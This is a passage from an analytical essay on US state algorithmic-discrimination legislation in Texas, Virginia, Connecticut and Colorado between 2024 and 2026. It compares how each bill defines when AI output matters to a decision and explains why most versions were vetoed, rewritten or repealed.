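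The draft ran to 41 pages and went well beyond high-risk systems. It would also have created an advisory AI Council, grants for workforce training and a sandbox program in which companies could try out AI under supervision, and added AI provisions to the state's privacy law. Capriglione revised the text before filing it as HB 1709, and Dean Ball thought some of the changes improved the bill and others made it worse. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025), he called HB 1709 by far the most aggressive AI regulation the country had seen with a serious chance of passing. Texas later enacted the much narrower HB 149 instead.

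By contrast, the Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* defines a high-risk system as one "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision, or to be a substantial factor in one. Colorado also uses the phrase "substantial factor", but with a different meaning. In Virginia, the output also had to be the "principal basis" of the decision, as WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) pointed out.

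Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* took "principal basis" to mean that a system operates "without human oversight". On that reading, the employer's best defense is the recruiter's involvement. Any dispute would be about how much the recruiter actually did, and the employer would hold most of the evidence, as the coalition in Colorado had warned. The vendor could also rely on Virginia's exemption for preparatory tasks.

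Alston & Bird explained that the word "intended" might also exclude a system from Virginia's bill if its developer had not meant it for high-risk uses, even if a deployer used it for one. Colorado's act applied based on how a system was actually used. A recruiter who pasted 200 résumés into a general chatbot and asked for the best 20 would have brought the chatbot under Colorado's act, but perhaps not under Virginia's bill.

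It is unclear whether Virginia's bill protected job applicants. Greenberg Traurig noted that it would not apply to residents acting in a "commercial or employment context", but WilmerHale found its definition of consequential decisions similar to Colorado's, which includes employment. If applying for a job counts as acting in an employment context, the bill would not have covered hiring software, regardless of what the recruiter did. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide the question.

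### Colorado's "materially influence" test

When Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, it dropped the term "substantial factor". The new law, SB 26-189, applies to technology that processes personal data and generates an output "used to materially influence" a consequential decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two laws (2026), this means the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning more than trivial.

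The table applies four of the tests to the invented employer, leaving aside the exemptions and the doubt about job applicants in Virginia. In the last column, a more conscientious recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as one consideration among several.

| Text | How much the output must matter | Recruiter interviews the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 200 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
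| Texas draft, October 2024 | "considered solely or with other criteria" | Applies | Applies |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | "capable of altering the outcome" | Applies | Applies if the ranking could tip a close call |
| Virginia HB 2094, 2025 | "principal basis" | Doubtful | Probably does not apply |
| Colorado SB 26-189, 2026 | "non-de minimis factor" | Applies | Applies unless the ranking's influence was trivial |

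Specialists disagree about whether Colorado's new test is narrower than the old one. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) thinks it is, because the technology must now process personal data and produce output that people use in making the decision. Previously, the output only had to be capable of altering the outcome. Mintz, by contrast, says in the title of *Colorado’s Not Finished Regulating AI* (2026) that the new law "Expands Scope". Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* calls the law "decidedly narrower", but mostly because it drops the duty of care and the mandatory impact assessments and risk management programs. The law could drop these requirements and still apply to more companies.

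On the wording alone, FPF's case is weaker than it first appears. Job applications are full of personal data, so the personal data requirement changes nothing for the recruiter. The old act already required an output to assist in the decision, which it could hardly do if nobody used it.

The threshold could end up higher or lower than in 2024. Suppose the employer scores applicants out of 100 and the software supplies five of the points. Those five could decide a close case, so the 2024 test was met, but someone could now argue that they are too few to matter. If the recruiter instead uses the software's ranking only to confirm choices already made, the ranking may be unable to change the outcome but still be more than a trivial part of how the recruiter decides. FPF thought the new definition of a consequential decision was "potentially broader" than the old one.

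Colorado's attorney general can settle some of this by writing rules. On July 13, 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) sent comments to the state's Department of Law asking for regulations that would clear up "compliance ambiguities" in the new law. *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* summarizes those comments.

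## Why most versions were vetoed, rewritten or repealed

When Colorado's task force reported its disagreements in February 2025, legislators in many other states were working on similar bills. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) lists sixteen states besides Virginia and Texas where legislators introduced algorithmic discrimination bills that year. By late March, the bills in five of them had died or appeared dead.

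### Virginia

Virginia's legislature was the first to pass such a bill in 2025. Andrews reports in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that the Senate approved HB 2094 on February 20 by 21 votes to 19, and the House approved it by 51 to 47. The bill's sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, said she had worked on it for over a year with "tens and tens of stakeholders", and that each had gained something and given something up.

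The bill was weaker than Colorado's act. It did not cover access to government services such as Medicaid, require public disclosures, or make developers summarize their training data. These concessions won over a few businesses, and representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a committee that they supported the amended text.

Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's bill on March 24. In his veto message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers. He thought the bill's "rigid framework" would not suit a fast-moving industry and would be hardest on small firms without large legal departments. He also cited the 10,000 startups his administration had helped launch and his own executive order on AI.

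That order set standards for state agencies and the companies that sell them AI, so it would not protect someone whom a private employer's software had ranked 21st. Existing discrimination law would apply to that employer, but it is mostly used after somebody has been harmed and suspects the cause. HB 2094 would have required the employer to look for discrimination first.

Some accounts of the veto also mention compliance costs of nearly $30 million, a figure that does not appear in Youngkin's message. *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (National Law Review, 2025) gives it without a source while summarizing the message, so a reader could easily take it for the governor's own. Ogletree Deakins (2025), an employment law firm, credits it to unnamed "industry analysts".

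Opponents were circulating an estimate about ten times larger. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that the bill could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million. The trade publication CIO Dive traced the same number to an analysis his group had done in February. The smaller figure of "nearly $30 million" may be the result of someone dropping a zero from $290 million, or it may cover only developers.

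The $290 million figure is open to doubt. Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, and 17% of that is $290.7 million. Seventeen percent is also the upper estimate of how much the EU's AI Act could add to a company's AI spending, which Dean Ball used as a rough guide to the cost of the American bills. Kovacevich's article doesn't explain the calculation, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, his group took the highest estimate for a broader European law and applied it to the value of a whole industry, including companies that would never have sold a high-risk system.

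The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) reported that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was concerned that there had been no "proper analysis" of how the bill's liability and impact assessment rules would affect smaller businesses. Crenshaw (2025), writing for the Chamber, asked for a thorough review of how the bill fitted with existing Virginia law. That request was reasonable, but it was not evidence that the bill would ruin any business.

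Some groups that wanted AI regulation also welcomed the veto. The advocacy group EPIC said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that the bill's shortcomings would have made it "almost meaningless in practice". EPIC objected that the bill covered only systems intended to make consequential decisions autonomously and exempted the insurance and health care industries. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports urged legislators to set "their sights higher". But advocates disagreed about the bill. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit focused on the risks of generative AI, thought it put too much responsibility on deployers but called their obligations reasonable in practice.

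The bill seems unlikely to have been both nearly meaningless and ruinously expensive. Both complaints could be true only if companies would have spent a lot on lawyers to confirm they were exempt. That is possible, but the expense for any one firm would have been small.

Youngkin vetoed the bill outright, although he could have returned it with amendments and Maldonado had said she would keep working on it before it took effect in July 2026. Governor Polis had similar worries about Colorado's act in 2024, but he signed it and asked legislators to fix it. Virginia's bill had passed by majorities of only two and four votes, so its supporters had no realistic chance of getting the two-thirds they needed to override the veto.

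### Texas

In March 2025, before the Texas legislature could vote on his bill HB 1709, Giovanni Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which kept the name TRAIGA but dropped most of what HB 1709 had in common with Colorado's act. Keir Lamont had thought HB 1709's December text probably already reflected industry's comments, but the March rewrite went much further. Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025) attributes the rewrite to sharp criticism from industry and from state agencies, which doubted that Texas could enforce the original.

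HB 149 prohibits people from developing or using AI for certain purposes, which Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out* (2025) describes as intentionally discriminating, impairing constitutional rights, and inciting harmful or criminal acts. It has no general duty of care and does not require private companies to complete impact assessments. Pluribus News described the new bill as mainly about the state government's own use of AI, but also covering AI systems that discriminate by political viewpoint.

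HB 149 covers discrimination only when it is intentional. Suppose again that an employer's ranking software marks down older applicants, although neither the employer nor the vendor wanted it to. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a careless company could have been liable anyway, but under HB 149 the state would have to show that someone meant to discriminate. A vendor that never tests its product for age bias would therefore face little risk of liability. CIO Dive quotes Kim Miller of MultiState as saying that the bill "does not place requirements on any party to actively ensure" that AI has no discriminatory effects.

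The Texas attorney general did get one useful power, which is to require businesses to hand over "high-level" information about their systems, including descriptions of the training data, measures of performance and how they monitor the system after launch. Colorado wanted developers to document some of the same information, but in Texas the attorney general has to ask for it, and will usually do so only after suspecting a problem.

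The narrower bill passed easily. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) reports that the legislature approved it, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. Matthew Scherer, who had presented for the public interest coalition in Colorado, told Pluribus News that nobody had expected Texas to pass "strong AI regulation" that year. But a prominent Texas Republican had sponsored a much stronger bill for several months. The stronger bill's withdrawal, at most three weeks before Youngkin's veto, removed the best evidence that the model could win support in both parties.

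### Connecticut

In Connecticut, James Maroney tried again with SB 2 in 2025, and the bill again faced a threat from the governor's office. The Senate made larger concessions this time, and in May it passed what MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025) called a "dramatically scaled-back" version, without many of the documentation requirements and the obligations to reduce the risk of discrimination. The House still did not pass it.

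In 2024 Governor Ned Lamont objected to the sections setting out companies' duties. The Senate removed many of those duties in 2025, but the bill got no further than it had the year before, which makes it harder to blame the 2024 defeat on the details of the text. Perhaps the governor still objected to the duties that remained, or perhaps after two years he and the House leadership associated the bill's number with a fight they didn't want.

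Maroney succeeded in 2026 with SB 5, which covers frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI systems), chatbots, employment and content provenance (ways to tell where text or an image came from). It omits the rules on algorithmic discrimination that were the original purpose of SB 2. A legislative roundup on LexBlog reported in early May that SB 5 had passed and that the governor, who had opposed Maroney's earlier attempts, planned to sign it. It became law that month.

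### Colorado

Colorado had already enacted its law but never put it into force. In August 2025, after negotiations over amendments failed, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, described intensive lobbying before the delay and correctly warned that the delay gave the industry another session to get the act weakened or repealed.

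Polis then convened a working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. The public could not attend all of the group's meetings. It released a draft in March 2026, and the bill that followed, SB 26-189, was virtually identical with one exception, according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The legislature passed the bill on May 9, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Colorado Legislature Doubles Back on Risk-Based AI Act* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

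The table draws on the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, which dates the signing a day later.

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program and annual impact assessment | Yes, with an exemption for small deployers | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
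| What developers tell deployers | Documentation, including possible biases | A general statement on use, limitations and monitoring |
| Notice before the system is used | Yes, with details of its purpose and the decision | Yes, but only that it is in use and how to learn more |
| Explanation, correction and appeal after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes |

Job applicants therefore keep most of the rights in the original model, but employers and vendors do not have to do most of the work it required before anyone applied. If the software turns an applicant down, she can still find out that it played a part, correct wrong data about her and ask a person to reconsider. Connecticut's 2024 bill would have required that human review if it was "technically feasible". Colorado now requires it only as far as is "commercially reasonable", so an employer could refuse because of the expense.

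The law also covers fewer employment decisions. It applies only to hiring, a narrower scope than even the technology associations had proposed in 2024. If software selects an employee for dismissal, she gets none of these rights, although discrimination law still protects her.

That older law now determines who is responsible for discrimination. SB 26-189 makes clear that the older law applies to both developers and deployers, but developers may escape liability if a deployer used their product in a way they had not intended. Deployers can't use a contract to shift their liability to developers. The attorney general enforces the new law's own requirements, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation before they face any penalty.

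The new law is in one respect closer to what the public interest coalition wanted, since the coalition had objected to the duty of care. But the coalition also wanted the law to ban discriminatory systems and to require documents that would help people prove their case. Under the new law, an older applicant who suspects the ranking software of bias can learn that the employer used it, but her lawyer may have no impact assessment to request.

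Small businesses gain less from the 2026 law than the political argument for it suggests. The old exemption mostly freed small deployers from impact assessments and risk programs. The 2026 law has no exemption for small deployers, but it doesn't require those assessments or programs of anyone, so a firm with twenty employees is roughly where it was, while larger companies save the most work.

### The lawsuit and the federal government

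In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* explains that xAI argued the act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. xAI mainly challenged the rules on algorithmic discrimination. SB 26-189 removes many of those rules, so some or all of the claims may be moot.

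The suit led to a stay of enforcement, but no court had ruled that the act was unconstitutional. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) points out that enforcement was stayed because the working group's bill would probably replace the act. Davis Wright Tremaine thought in May that the case could still delay the new law. The title of Arnold & Porter's July article indicates that the Federal Trade Commission was not satisfied with the narrower version either.

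The dates don't fit very well with the idea that federal pressure killed the Colorado act. The working group published its draft the month before xAI sued. Polis had stated his reservations in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and Connecticut's governor had stopped SB 2 the same month. President Trump's executive order criticizing state laws on algorithmic discrimination came in December 2025, four months after Colorado first delayed its act. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation earlier in 2025 but had dropped the idea by July, so the immediate threat from Congress had passed when Colorado postponed its law in August.

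The change of administration probably made opposition easier. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in February 2025, weeks before Capriglione's reversal and Youngkin's veto. Youngkin's message never mentions the federal government, but a Republican governor had little need to say that the White House would approve. Polis, a Democrat, publicly supported the proposed moratorium, EPIC says, while his state's attorney general opposed it. His doubts about state regulation were evidently not just a response to pressure from Washington.

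### Cost, lobbying and the fear of acting alone

Governors in both parties resisted these bills on similar grounds, arguing that they would cost small companies too much and drive innovation elsewhere. The evidence for this was thin. Virginia's $290 million cost figure appears to have come from Europe, and Colorado replaced its act before any company had to comply with it, so there was no actual compliance cost to measure there.

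Companies' interests also differed. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that well-resourced, risk-averse firms may prefer detailed rules because they then know what a regulator expects, while a startup may prefer a vaguer law and accept the risk of going to court. This is consistent with Microsoft and IBM's support for SB 2 in 2024. It also means that concern for small firms was probably more than a pretext, even if the figures were poor.

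Lobbying clearly mattered, but it is harder to say how much. The sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law told fellow legislators that it could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending on AI policy. His defeat gave him a reason to blame lobbying, but the history of the replacement bill partly supports his claim. In Texas, state agencies had their own objections, so industry was not the only force behind the rewrite. In Virginia, the final bill failed even though some business groups supported it.

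Fear of acting alone mattered more than it first appears, because each state's hesitation became an argument against acting in the next. Kovacevich told Youngkin to learn from Colorado, where legislators were already thinking of rolling back parts of their act. Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, HB 2094. The Future of Privacy Forum then listed other states' failure to enact similar laws, which had left Colorado an outlier, among the reasons Colorado changed course. A working law in a second state might have ended this cycle. Virginia came closest, but its bill had so many exemptions that advocates who might have defended it were pleased by the veto.

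The drafting disputes that Lamont described in December 2024 hurt the bills indirectly. No governor vetoed a bill over the meaning of "substantial factor", but each attempt to satisfy companies lost the bills some support among consumer and civil rights groups without winning over the governors. Legislators never really settled the disputes. Texas dropped the duties that made the definitions important, Connecticut's Senate cut many of those duties, and Colorado stopped using the term "algorithmic discrimination".

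Lamont's expectations from that month hold up fairly well. The four states he had named did take up automated decisions next, though in California regulators did so, adopting detailed rules under the state's privacy law in 2025. He was also right that Colorado would probably amend its act before it took effect, and that this would complicate agreement between states. He suggested that the act "may serve as a template," which proved true of the bills legislators introduced but not of the laws they enacted. He did not forecast that Colorado would abandon the template.

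### Narrower bills

States remained interested in AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and still listed uncertainty over definitions as a "core challenge" for 2026. By early 2026, legislators had introduced at least 240 more, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Bills covering many industries at once had become even rarer, and legislators were writing separate bills for health care, mental health and employment. New York's A 773, which reached a third reading in 2026, covers only automated tools that banks use for lending.

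States also kept copying each other. California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in 2025, and New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act that closely followed it. Illinois became the third state with such a law when it passed SB 315. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, calls this a shared "template" in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) and complains that it may suit the largest developers better than the small companies building on their models. These laws target catastrophic risks and place no duties on an employer that buys software to rank job applicants.
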